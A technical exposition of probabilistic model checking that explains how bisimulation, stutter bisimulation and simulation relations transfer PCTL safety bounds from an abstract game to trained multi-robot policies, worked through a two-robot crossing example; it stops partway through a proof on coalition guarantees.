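# Probabilistic bisimulation and the transfer of PCTL safety guarantees from an abstract game to learned multi-agent policies

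## The question, the models and the logic

Probabilistic model checking is a family of automatic methods for calculating how likely a system is to do something its designers want or fear, such as delivering a message or hitting another vehicle. The user supplies a mathematical model of the system and a formula that states the requirement, and the model checker returns a yes or no, or the probability. The first algorithms date from the 1980s and were used to prove randomised programs correct. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace later applications from network protocols, airbags and spacecraft to robots and other autonomous systems.

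The calculation needs the whole model, which grows quickly with the number of agents because every combination of their situations is a separate state. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) test their method on a flag-collection game and count about 15,000 states for one agent and about 820 million for three. Verification can still be possible with that many states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to an analysis of Bluetooth that handled models of more than 10 billion states, helped by the protocol's regularity. An environment built for training neural networks may be less regular.

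The usual remedy, abstraction, is to merge states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the requirement, check the requirement on the smaller model, and apply the result to the larger one. Probabilistic bisimulation is the classical condition for the last step to be sound. It relates two states only if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each class of related states.

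El Mqirmi and colleagues apply this plan to teams that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error guided by rewards. They derive a small game from the large one, generate candidate behaviours for the team in the small game, and check them with the model checker Storm. They then choose a behaviour that meets the safety requirements and train the agents in the large game, while a shield blocks actions that the chosen behaviour does not allow. Storm checks only the behaviour in the small game, so the question is when its result implies that the trained neural networks are safe in the large one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists multi-agent systems among the field's open challenges because their safety emerges from the interaction of the agents, so checking each agent alone is not enough.

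### Chains, decision processes and games

A Markov chain moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a matrix P in which P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and a labelling L that gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "collision" or "goal". A formula can refer to a state only through its labels, so two states with the same labels can satisfy different formulas only if they differ in what may follow them. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probability of every event discussed below.

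A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. The choice can stand for several things, according to Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*: the decisions of a controller, an environment whose behaviour nobody knows, the order in which parallel components run, or detail that the modeller left out. An MDP by itself therefore has no single probability of collision. It acquires one only together with a policy, a rule that settles the choices. (The literature also uses the words strategy, scheduler and adversary.)

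In general, a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always assigns probability 1 to one action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines policies as deterministic. This restriction doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of an event such as a collision, because some deterministic policy attains each of them. But it matters when the policy is a trained network that outputs probabilities.

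An MDP together with a policy forms a purely random process called the induced Markov chain. If the policy is memoryless, the chain has the same states as the MDP. If the policy depends on history, the chain's states are histories, and there may be infinitely many, but a finite chain suffices when the policy has finite memory.

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents who act at the same time. Shapley introduced these games in the 1950s (*Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2023), and verification researchers call them concurrent stochastic games. Each of n agents has its own set of actions. In state s, each agent chooses an action, these form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the game moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). El Mqirmi and colleagues also give each agent a reward function and the game a discount factor. The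 agents need these to learn, but neither affects the probability of a collision once the policies are fixed.

A joint policy is a tuple (π₁, …, πₙ) with one policy for each agent. If the policies are memoryless and the agents randomise independently, the induced Markov chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σₐ π₁(a₁ | s) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all joint actions. One can also forget who chooses what and treat the team as a single controller whose actions are the joint actions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, build this view into their definition: a concurrent stochastic game contains an MDP over joint actions. The single controller can do everything the separate agents can do, and it can also coordinate their random choices. A bound that holds for every policy of the controller therefore holds for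 every joint policy of the agents.

### Two robots at a crossing

From here on, we use the example of a game in which two robots share a crossing. Each time they reach it, each robot either goes or yields. If both go, they collide with probability 0.1. If only one goes, the probability is 0.01. If both yield, nothing happens. The game is similar to, but simpler than, an example in the 2021 review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in which two robots move in opposite directions along a corridor of three cells and may crash if they head for the same cell.

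As a Markov game this needs only two states, "clear" and "collision". Each crossing counts as one step, even if both robots yield. From "clear", the joint action (go, go) leads to "collision" with probability 0.1 and back to "clear" with probability 0.9. The other joint actions work the same way with their own probabilities. The game never leaves "collision". This two-state model is the abstract game. The concrete game would include the robots' positions, speeds, battery levels and sensor readings.

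Each joint policy turns the game into a different Markov chain. If each robot tosses a fair coin at every crossing to decide whether to go or yield, both go with probability 1/4, exactly one goes with probability 1/2, and both yield with probability 1/4. The induced chain therefore moves from "clear" to "collision" with probability 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03.

### PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a language for bounds on such probabilities. It began as a logic for Markov chains. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, then gave algorithms for systems that mix probability with open choices, and showed that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The logic has two kinds of formula. State formulas Φ are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ are true or false of an infinite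 run:

```
Φ ::= true | a | Φ ∧ Φ | ¬Φ | P⋈p [ψ]
ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U≤k Φ | Φ U Φ
```

Here a is a label, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. The path formula X Φ ("next") is true of a run if Φ holds in the next state. Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is true if Φ₂ holds in some state and Φ₁ holds in every earlier state. Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ ("bounded until") also requires Φ₂ to hold within k steps. F Φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U Φ, and F≤k Φ means that Φ holds within k steps.

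The safety property for the robots is

P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision],

or in words: the probability of a collision within five crossings is at most 0.05. Users often prefer to write safety as "always not", with an operator G for "always". The two forms are equivalent, since the probability of staying clear of collisions for five steps is at least 0.95 exactly when the probability of a collision in those steps is at most 0.05.

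The step bound is essential to this example. If one robot goes and the other yields at every crossing, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059 within six crossings and 1 over an unlimited number. This policy therefore satisfies the five-step property but violates the version without a bound, P≤0.05 [F collision].

In a Markov chain, the operator P has only one possible meaning, because the chain determines the probability of every path formula. In an MDP, that probability depends on the policy. Under the standard definition, which Forejt and colleagues set out in full, P⋈p [ψ] holds in a state if the probability of ψ from that state satisfies the bound under every policy. A model checker therefore computes the maximum probability over all policies to check an upper bound, and the minimum to check a lower bound.

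For a property with a step bound the computation is short. Let x(k) be the highest probability, starting from "clear", of a collision within k crossings. Then x(0) = 0, and

x(k) = max over joint actions of [ q + (1 − q) · x(k − 1) ],

where q is the collision probability of the joint action: 0, 0.01 or 0.1. The expression in brackets grows with q, so the maximum always lies at (go, go). Five rounds give 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.3439 and 0.40951. The maximum ranges over every policy, including those that randomise or react to earlier crossings, and it is far above 0.05. The property is false in the two-robot game.

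### All policies or one policy

That negative answer means that the game alone does not make the robots safe, though they may still be safe. The 2021 review distinguishes verification, where the bound must hold for all policies, from strategy synthesis, where the task is to find one policy under which it holds. Successful verification gives an all-policies guarantee, meaning that the bound holds whatever the agents do in this model. Checking the Markov chain that a particular joint policy induces gives a one-policy guarantee, which covers only that joint policy.

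Work on trained agents often uses the one-policy reading with little comment. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, Gross (2025) interprets PCTL on the chain induced by the trained joint policy, so "P(F collision)" is the probability that these particular agents eventually collide. El Mqirmi and colleagues also restrict the abstract game to one joint policy before they check it. The same formula can therefore describe a game or a team, and a reader told only that "the model satisfies the property" cannot know which.

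For the two robots the difference decides the answer:

| Joint policy | Collision probability per crossing | Within five crossings | At most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 0 | 0 | yes |
| One goes, the other yields | 0.01 | 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049 | yes |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.03 | 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.141 | no |
| Both always go | 0.1 | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 | no |

The go/yield policy narrowly meets the safety bound. Other joint policies fail it, so safety can be guaranteed only for individual policies, not for all of them. Two robots that always yield are perfectly safe but never reach their goals, so designers usually pair a safety bound with a performance requirement. El Mqirmi and colleagues, for example, also require the agents to reach their goal with at least a given probability.

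In a Markov chain, either P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] or P>0.05 [F≤5 collision] is true. In the two-robot game both are false, because some policies keep the probability at or below 0.05 and others exceed it. The formula ¬P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] is therefore true, but it means only that at least one policy breaks the bound. Forejt and colleagues use negation in the same way to state that a good policy exists, since ¬P>0.05 [F≤5 collision] is true if some policy keeps the probability at or below 0.05. The existence of such a policy is not evidence that a trained pair of robots will follow it.

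An all-policies guarantee is much more useful than a one-policy guarantee to someone who trains agents. It covers both well-trained and badly trained networks. It even covers agents during training, because a learner's next action depends on what has happened so far and on random draws, and the general definition of a policy allows both. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their 2021 review that none of the models they cover can represent agents that learn and adapt, which they name as a limitation. This limitation matters little for an all-policies guarantee, provided the game itself stays the same, but it matters a great deal for a one-policy guarantee because every update of the network produces a policy that nobody has checked.

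A designer can sometimes turn the weaker guarantee into the stronger one by changing the game, which is the idea behind shields. If a traffic light stopped both robots from going at once, the highest collision probability per crossing would be 0.01, and every remaining policy would satisfy the five-step property.

### From the abstract game to the trained robots

Suppose a model checker has confirmed the go/yield policy in the two-state game, and two robots have since learned to drive in a detailed simulator. The argument that the real robots will collide with probability at most 0.05 in five crossings has four links.

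1. The real environment matches the concrete game. Somebody estimated the 0.01, perhaps from logged crossings, and the estimate has an error. If the data allow any value from 0.008 to 0.012, the worst case for the go/yield policy is 1 − 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.059, and the property fails. Interval MDPs build such ranges into the model and require the bound to hold for every value in them.

2. The concrete game matches the abstract game. The two-state model merges all situations without a collision into one. Suppose the concrete game also records whether the floor is wet, and that under the go/yield policy the collision probability is 0.005 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one. No single number is then right for the merged state. A pair that starts on a wet floor, in a building where the floor stays wet, collides within five crossings with probability 0.141, even if 0.01 is a fair average over all floors.

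3. The verifier is right about the abstract game. Model checkers are software, and for properties without a step bound most of them use value iteration, which approaches the true probability without necessarily reaching it. Variants with sound error bounds exist, and Volk and colleagues describe the computed probabilities as correct up to a precision guarantee. A step-bounded property needs only finitely many rounds, as in the calculation above. The margin still counts: the go/yield policy passes by less than 0.001, so a numerical error of that size could reverse the answer.

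4. The learned policy matches the verified policy. The model checker examined a rule for two abstract states, while the robots follow networks that take in positions and speeds. Training rewards them for results, which need not include staying close to the rule. If both robots go at just one of the five crossings and keep to the go/yield policy at the other four, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.135. An all-policies guarantee would make this link unnecessary.

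Bisimulation concerns only the match between the concrete game and the abstract game. In a Markov chain, bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same PCTL formulas (Katoen, 2018, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*). Bisimulation cannot correct a wrong estimate of the 0.01, an error in the software, or a robot that has learned to go when it should yield.

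## Proofs about exact abstractions: what a bisimulation quotient preserves

An abstraction is exact if every PCTL formula has the same truth value in a concrete state as in the abstract state that replaces it. There are infinitely many formulas, so nobody can check them one by one. *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (Larsen and Skou, 1989) introduced probabilistic bisimulation, a condition on single steps that guarantees that the truth values match for every formula.

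### Bisimulation and the quotient

An equivalence relation on the states of a Markov chain divides them into classes. It is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions:

- L(s) = L(t), so the two states have the same labels;
- P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every class C, where P(s, C) is the sum of P(s, s′) over all s′ in C.

Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation relates them. Of their transition probabilities, only the total into each equivalence class matters, so bisimilar states may have entirely different successors. Katoen points out that Kemeny and Snell described the same condition, without the labels, in 1960 and called it lumpability.

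The quotient has one state for each class. That state has the same labels as the members of its class and moves to the state for class D with probability P(s, D), where s is any member. The second condition ensures that P(s, D) is the same for every member.

Segala and Lynch adapted the definition to MDPs, and *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) restates it. For every action available in s, there must be a choice among the actions of t, randomized if necessary, that leads to each class with the same probability. The same must hold with s and t exchanged. Action names don't matter because they cannot appear in PCTL formulas. A Markov game fits this definition if the team is treated as a single controller that picks joint actions, but properties about some agents playing against others need a finer relation.

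Suppose the concrete game for the two robots has a left lane and a right lane. Both lanes have the same collision probabilities as the original crossing, but they differ in what comes next. After a crossing without a collision, the next crossing is in the left lane with probability 0.8 if the last one was, and with probability 0.3 if it was not. When both robots go, the numbers are:

| From | To left | To right | To collision | To either lane |
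|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The rows give different probabilities to the individual lanes but the same total probability to the class {left, right}. The same is true for the other joint actions, so the lanes are bisimilar, and the quotient is a game with two states, "clear" and "collision".

Here the right classes are easy to guess. In a large model an algorithm called partition refinement finds them:

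1. Put all states with the same labels into one block.
2. Within each block, compare the states' probabilities of moving into every current block, and split the block wherever they differ. In an MDP, compare the available actions and their mixtures instead, which takes a linear program.
3. Repeat the comparison with the new blocks until nothing splits.

Blocks only get smaller, so the procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. It separates two states only when no bisimulation can relate them, so the result is the smallest possible quotient.

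Partition refinement may need more than one round. In a variant of the go/yield example, the robots stay in the lane where they start, and the roof leaks over the left lane. The policy's collision probability is still 0.005 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one. Both lanes start dry and the right lane stays dry, but after each crossing without a collision, the left lane's floor turns wet with probability 0.1 and never dries. Refinement begins with the blocks {left, right, wet} and {collision}. The first round splits off "wet" because its collision probability is higher. The second round separates "left" from "right" because "left" moves to "wet" with probability 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.0995 and "right" never does. Every state is then in its own block, so the quotient is as large as the original.

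The size of the reduction depends on the model's symmetry. For a group communication protocol for wireless networks, Katoen reports that the quotient reduces the smallest version from 1,125 states to 71 and the largest from 3.1 million to about 136,000. The 16- to 23-fold reduction makes the analysis 6 to 11 times faster. But in a simulator with speeds and sensor noise, few pairs of states will have exactly equal probabilities, and relating states whose probabilities differ slightly requires an approximate relation.

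### Why the quotient satisfies the same formulas

Every concrete state is bisimilar to its own class in the quotient, so we only need to prove that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula.

For a single label, the claim is part of the definition of bisimulation. If it holds for Φ₁ and Φ₂, it also holds for Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ and ¬Φ₁. The remaining case is P⋈p [ψ], where ψ is built from Φ₁ and Φ₂ with "next", "until" or "bounded until". By the induction hypothesis, each of Φ₁ and Φ₂ is true either in all states of a class or in none, so whether a run satisfies ψ depends only on the sequence of classes it visits. We must still show that every sequence of classes has the same probability from any two bisimilar states.

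In a Markov chain this is immediate. The probability of passing through C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ is P(C₀, C₁) · … · P(Cₙ₋₁, Cₙ), and individual states do not appear in the product. Katoen also gives an argument that is closer to what a model checker computes. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a set G of goal states, where G is a union of classes. Over the states outside G that can reach it, these numbers are the unique solution of the equations

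x(s) = P(s, G) + Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′).

Solving the corresponding equations for the quotient gives a value for each class. Assigning that value to every member of the class satisfies the original equations, and because their solution is unique, the assigned values are the concrete probabilities.

In an MDP the proof also has to translate policies. Let s and t be bisimilar, and let σ be any policy from s. The claim is that t has a policy τ under which every sequence of classes has the same probability as under σ. To build τ, suppose the run from t has so far passed through the classes C₀, …, Cₙ. Consider all histories h from s that pass through the same classes, and give each pair of a history h and an action a the weight

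w(h, a) = Pr_σ(h) · σ(a | h) / Pr_σ(C₀ … Cₙ).

This is the probability, under σ, that the history is h and the next action is a, given the classes visited so far. The policy τ draws a pair (h, a) with these weights. It then plays whatever choice of actions in its own current state matches a in the last state of h. Such a choice exists because the two states are in the same class. The probability that the next class is D is then

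Σ w(h, a) · P(last(h), a, D) = Pr_σ(C₀ … Cₙ D) / Pr_σ(C₀ … Cₙ),

exactly as under σ. If the two policies agree on all sequences up to length n, they therefore agree on all sequences of length n + 1. It follows that the highest and the lowest probability of ψ are the same from s as from t, and P⋈p [ψ] is true in both or in neither. This completes the induction.

The translated policy can be more complicated than the original. In the first two-lane game, where the lane changes at random, consider the policy that makes both robots go in the left lane and yield in the right. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness, but the abstract game does not record the lane. If the robots start on the left, the matching abstract policy makes both go at the first crossing. At the second, the concrete robots are on the left with probability 0.8, so the abstract policy makes both go with probability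 0.8 and both yield with probability 0.2. Surviving the second crossing makes it slightly more likely that the robots were on the right, where they yield. At the third crossing, the probability that both go is therefore (0.72 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.92 ≈ 0.69. The abstract policy thus needs memory to count crossings, and it must use a single random draw to choose both robots' actions. A central controller can do this, but two robots that randomise independently cannot.

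Matching a policy can require randomness even without hidden information. Suppose the right lane offers one more joint action, a slow passage by both robots with collision probability 0.05. In the left lane, going together with probability 1/2 and yielding together with probability 1/2 has the same effect. The lanes are still bisimilar in the sense of Segala and Lynch, but a policy for the left lane can match the slow passage only by randomizing. Song and colleagues mention that Segala and Lynch also considered a stricter relation, which requires each action to be matched by a single action. Under that relation, these lanes would not be bisimilar. If both models admit only deterministic policies, their highest and lowest probabilities still agree, although individual policies in one model may have no match in the other.

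Translating a policy from the abstract game to the concrete game is simpler than the reverse. The robots look up the class of their current state and play an action that matches the abstract policy's choice for that class. A bound verified for an abstract policy therefore holds for this concrete copy, but it does not cover a trained network, which is usually not a copy.

### Why a failed bisimulation does not refute the property

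The converse of the preservation theorem also holds for Markov chains. If two states are not bisimilar, some PCTL formula is true in one and false in the other. According to Katoen, such a formula can be written using only labels, "and", "or" and upper bounds on the probability of "next". But states that are not bisimilar may still agree on the formula the designer cares about. In the building with the leaking roof, the probability of a collision within five crossings is 0.046 from the left lane and 0.025 from the right. Only the right lane satisfies a bound of 0.03, but both lanes satisfy the bound of 0.05.

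With choices the converse itself fails, as Song and colleagues show with a small example. Two states s and r have the same labels, and each action leads at once to one of three final states with different labels. State s offers actions A and B. State r offers A, B and M:

| Action | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

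No mixture of A and B equals M. To reach state 1 with probability 0.4, the mixture must weight A and B equally, and then it reaches state 2 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. So s and r are not bisimilar, but they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. For any set of final states, the probability of ending in that set under M lies between the probabilities under A and B. The probability of ending in state 1 or 2, for example, is 0.6 under A, 0.9 under B and 0.7 under M. A PCTL formula depends only on the highest and lowest probability of one event at a time, and M changes none of these. Bisimulation requires a single choice that matches the probabilities of all classes at once.

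Song and colleagues go on to define weaker relations that coincide exactly with PCTL equivalence. However, states related in this way can satisfy different formulas once they are combined with another component. For example, suppose s or r runs alongside a component that makes one random move, to t₁ with probability 0.4 or to t₂ with probability 0.6, and the components move one at a time. With s or r moving first, the probability of ending in state 1 together with t₂ or in state 3 together with t₁ is 0.34 under A and B, but 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36 under M. The bound P≤0.34 therefore holds with s and fails with r, although s and r alone satisfy the same formulas. Segala and Lynch's relation is preserved when components are combined in this way. A designer who wants to shrink each robot's model separately and then assemble the results needs this property, and so has reason to keep the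 stricter relation.

### Stutter bisimulation and the loss of step counts

Exact bisimulation compares models step by step, so it cannot merge a robot's long approach to the crossing into one state. Stutter bisimulation can, because it allows a state to take any number of silent steps (steps within its own class) before matching a move. The relation does not depend on how long a run spends in a class, so the logic it preserves must exclude the operators that count steps, "next" and "bounded until".

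Suppose two robots move one at a time. Robot A has five entries to write in its log, and robot B has one crossing to make, which ends in a collision with probability 0.1. B may cross before, between or after the log entries. Because the robots are independent, a model checker can use a smaller model in which A always finishes its log first. The only label is "collision", so the log entries are silent steps. B eventually crosses in both models, so the probability of ever colliding is 0.1 under every policy, and bounds on F collision carry over. Bounds on F≤5 collision do not, because no collision can happen before the sixth step in the smaller model. P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] is therefore true there, but it is false in the full model, where B can cross first and collide with probability 0.1. Checking only the smaller model would make the system appear safer than it is.

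The example extends one by Größer, Norman and colleagues in *On Reduction Criteria for Probabilistic Reward Models*. They study this way of shrinking models, which is called partial order reduction. The method keeps only some of the actions in each state. Where it drops any, the actions it keeps must not change the labels, and the dropped actions must be independent of the kept ones, so that the dropped actions can still happen later with the same effect. Two further conditions rule out subtler errors.

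The branching condition ensures that silent steps remove no options. Suppose one robot can silently commit to going. The label is "clear" before and after, but the robot can no longer yield, so there is no longer a guarantee that some policy avoids a collision. If a relation ignored this step, the abstraction would not show when the danger arises. A stutter bisimulation therefore requires every state on a silent path to stay in the class where the path began. Größer and colleagues use a condition that is easy to check during the construction. If the method drops any actions in a state, it must keep exactly one, and that action must lead to a single successor with probability 1.

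The divergence condition concerns silent steps that never end. If robot A wrote to its log forever, a reduced model that always let A move first would never reach the crossing, so it would be safe even though the full model was not. Partial order reduction prevents this by requiring every cycle of the reduced model to contain a state in which all actions remain. Stutter bisimulation in general requires that if one state can stay in its class forever, every related state can too. Without this condition, the robots could be certain to reach their goal in the quotient even though the concrete robots may wait at the crossing forever. When all these conditions hold, the full and reduced models satisfy the same PCTL formulas that use neither "next" nor step bounds.

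Größer and colleagues assign each action a number, called its reward, and express deadlines as bounds on the total reward instead of the number of steps. The reduction also preserves properties with these bounds if every silent action it moves forward has reward 0. In the log example, if each crossing has reward 1 and each log entry has reward 0, "at most a 5% chance of a collision within five crossings" has the same truth value in both models. This requirement is probably also more meaningful to a designer than one that counts steps. Größer and colleagues give the example of two processes that request a shared resource over an unreliable channel. The reduction shrinks the model from 16 states to 10 and preserves, for example, the probability that a process gains access within six requests.

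If silent actions do carry positive rewards, which here measure time or resources used, the reduced model may use more than the full one but never less. A guarantee of reaching the goal within a given total reward, with at least a given probability, therefore still carries over to the full model. In this case, Größer and colleagues cannot preserve an upper bound on the probability of a collision within a given total reward.

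### Why safety needs only a simulation

Bisimulation requires each model to match the other's behavior. A simulation relation requires only that the abstract model can do everything the concrete one can, which is enough to give an upper bound on the probability of a bad event. If the abstract model can do more, the bound may be too pessimistic, but it is still correct.

*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses a construction that always produces an abstract MDP that simulates the concrete model. The construction can merge any states that have the same labels, even if their probabilities differ. Each merged state gets every action of every member, with each action's transition probabilities summed within each class of merged states. The additional choices in the abstract MDP represent the information lost in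 merging, namely which concrete state the system is in.

A short induction shows why this is sound. Let x(k, s) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from the concrete state s, and let X(k, C) be the same quantity for the abstract state C. For k = 0 both are 1 or both are 0, because merged states have the same labels. Suppose x(k, s′) ≤ X(k, D) whenever s′ belongs to D. Then, for a state s in C that is not itself bad,

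x(k + 1, s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(k, s′) ≤ maxₐ Σ P(s, a, D) · X(k, D) ≤ X(k + 1, C).

The first sum runs over concrete states and the second over classes. The last inequality holds because every action available in s is also available in C, which may have others. Letting k go to infinity gives the same result for properties without a step bound.

In the building with the leaking roof, partition refinement could merge nothing. Simulation permits more. Take the left lane as the starting point and the bound of 0.05 within five crossings:

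| States merged | Size of the model | Highest collision probability | Property shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 states | 0.046 | yes |
| Left and right | 3 states | 0.046 | yes |
| Left, right and wet | 2 states | 0.141 | no |

Merging the two lanes lets the model checker choose before every crossing whether the left or the right lane's probabilities apply. The worst choice is always the left lane, where the floor may turn wet, and the result still meets the bound. The three-state model therefore proves the property for both lanes, although they are not bisimilar. The two-state model is too coarse because it lets the model checker choose the wet floor from the first crossing on, which is impossible for robots that start on a dry floor.

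A failure of this kind is called a spurious counterexample. Chadha and Viswanathan describe a procedure that extracts from the abstract model a small part that violates the property, then tests whether the concrete model can reproduce it. If it can, the concrete model violates the property too. If it can't, the procedure splits the merged state where the reproduction fails and repeats the analysis. In the example, it would separate "wet" from the two dry lanes and arrive at the three-state model. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but finding one from which nothing more can be removed takes polynomial time.

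The argument extends from single bounds to a whole fragment of PCTL. A formula belongs to the safety fragment of Chadha and Viswanathan if it combines labels and their negations, by "and" and "or", with upper bounds on "next" and "until". Inside an upper bound the formulas must be of the opposite type, which uses negated upper bounds. For example,

P≤0.01 [F ¬P≤0.5 [F collision]]

limits the probability of ever reaching a state in which some policy collides with probability above 0.5. If a state in the abstract model satisfies a safety formula, so does every concrete state that it simulates.

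*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) defines a safety property of Markov chains as one whose every violation shows up within finitely many steps. Upper bounds of the form "at most" qualify, but strict ones may not. Suppose an attempt ends in a collision with probability 0.4, succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise starts again. The probability of an eventual collision is 0.5, which violates the requirement "less than 0.5". But the probability of a collision within n attempts is 0.5 · (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which is below 0.5 for every n, so no finite number of attempts reveals the violation. The distinction matters for finding counterexamples, but a simulation transfers both kinds of upper bound.

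Katoen and colleagues give a fragment of PCTL that captures all safety properties expressible without strict bounds, and prove that on Markov chains simulation holds exactly when all formulas in this fragment transfer. They also identify "strong" safety properties, which stay true when steps are repeated or deleted. "With probability at least 0.95, never collide" is strong, but "collide within five steps with probability at most 0.05" is not, because deleting steps can move a later collision into the first five, which was the problem with the robot's log.

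Lower bounds also carry over in the robot models, because all probabilities leaving a state add up to 1 and each concrete policy has a matching abstract policy that gives every sequence of labels the same probability. If all abstract policies reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, all concrete policies therefore do too. Chadha and Viswanathan allow the probabilities to add up to less than 1, so a concrete run may stop partway. Such a run avoids collision but also fails to reach the goal, so only the upper bounds carry over.

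A simulation cannot transfer a claim that some good policy exists. Song and colleagues give an example in which the concrete state always moves to state 1, while the abstract state that simulates it can choose between state 1 and state 2. An abstract policy that reaches state 2 has no concrete counterpart. The same problem arises for the robots if a planner searches the two-state model for a safe joint policy and treats every choice in the model as one it controls. It will select the dry floor at each crossing and report a collision probability of 0.025, even if the robots are on a wet floor. The search is sound only if the planner controls the robots' actions and must succeed whichever floor occurs.

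## Proofs for several players: whose choices the guarantee covers

The preservation theorem for MDPs also covers a Markov game if a single controller picks all the agents' actions, and PCTL then keeps its usual meaning. This cooperative reading is enough for a guarantee that covers all policies.

The crossing game has no such guarantee for P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision]. Some joint policies meet the bound, but this helps only a designer who controls both robots. If two networks learn separately, each may learn a policy that works only if the other robot yields, and then both robots go. The designer of robot 1 therefore needs to know what robot 1 can guarantee by itself.

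### Guarantees for a coalition

*On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (Zhang and Pang, 2010) expresses such guarantees in probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL), which adds a set of agents, the coalition, to the probability operator of PCTL. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≤p [ψ] is true if the agents in A have policies that keep the probability of ψ at or below p, whatever policies the other agents follow. The model checker PRISM-games uses a related logic, rPATL, which also covers expected rewards such as time or energy.

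For the two robots, the choice of coalition decides whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] is true:

| Coalition A | Lowest collision probability A can guarantee | Formula true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.41 | no |
| Robot 1 | 0.049 | yes |
| Both robots | 0 | yes |

With an empty coalition, the formula has the standard PCTL meaning. Robot 1 alone can guarantee a bound of 0.049 by always yielding, because the collision probability per crossing is then at most 0.01. This guarantee assumes robot 1 follows that policy, but it holds for every policy of robot 2, even a badly trained one.

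Yielding is a deterministic policy, but some coalitions must randomise. Suppose each robot has to choose one of two doors at the same moment, and they collide if they choose the same one:

| | Robot 2: left | Robot 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: left | collision | no collision |
| Robot 1: right | no collision | collision |

If robot 1 always takes the left door, a hostile robot 2 can take it too. If robot 1 tosses a fair coin, the collision probability is 1/2 whatever robot 2 does. A single controller for both robots wouldn't need the coin, since it could send them to different doors.

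Ordinary bisimulation does not preserve what a coalition can guarantee. The two-door state is bisimilar to a state in which robot 2 alone decides whether a collision happens, because a single controller can cause or prevent the collision in both. But robot 1 can hold the collision probability at 1/2 only in the two-door state, since it has no influence in the other. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of this kind.

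### Probabilistic alternating simulation

To carry a coalition's guarantee from an abstract state s to a concrete state t, the relation between them must treat the two sides differently. Zhang and Pang group the agents into two players, the coalition and everyone else. A mixed choice is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A relation is a probabilistic alternating simulation if, whenever it relates s to t, the two states have the same labels and the following holds:

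1. For every mixed choice x₁ of the coalition in s,
2. there is a mixed choice y₁ of the coalition in t, such that
3. for every mixed reply y₂ of the others in t,
4. there is a mixed reply x₂ of the others in s that makes the two next-state distributions match.

Two distributions match if their probability can be split into pieces and paired so that the two pieces in each pair have equal probability and the relation holds between them. For an equivalence relation, two distributions match if they give every class the same probability. An alternating simulation that is also symmetric is an alternating bisimulation.

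In the one-player simulations used for safety, the abstract model may allow behavior that the concrete one does not. With several players, only the opponents may have extra options in the abstract game. The concrete coalition must be able to do everything the abstract coalition can.

A short induction shows that the guarantee carries over. Let u(k, s) be the lowest probability of a collision within k steps that the coalition can guarantee from s. The claim is that u(k, t) ≤ u(k, s) whenever the relation holds between s and t. For k = 0 this follows from the labels. For k + 1 steps from states without a collision, let x₁ be the coalition's best choice in s and y₁ its match in t. For any reply y₂ there is then a reply x₂ with

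Σ P(t, y₁, y₂, t′) · u(k, t′) ≤ Σ P(s, x₁, x₂, s′) · u(k, s′) ≤ u(k + 1, s).

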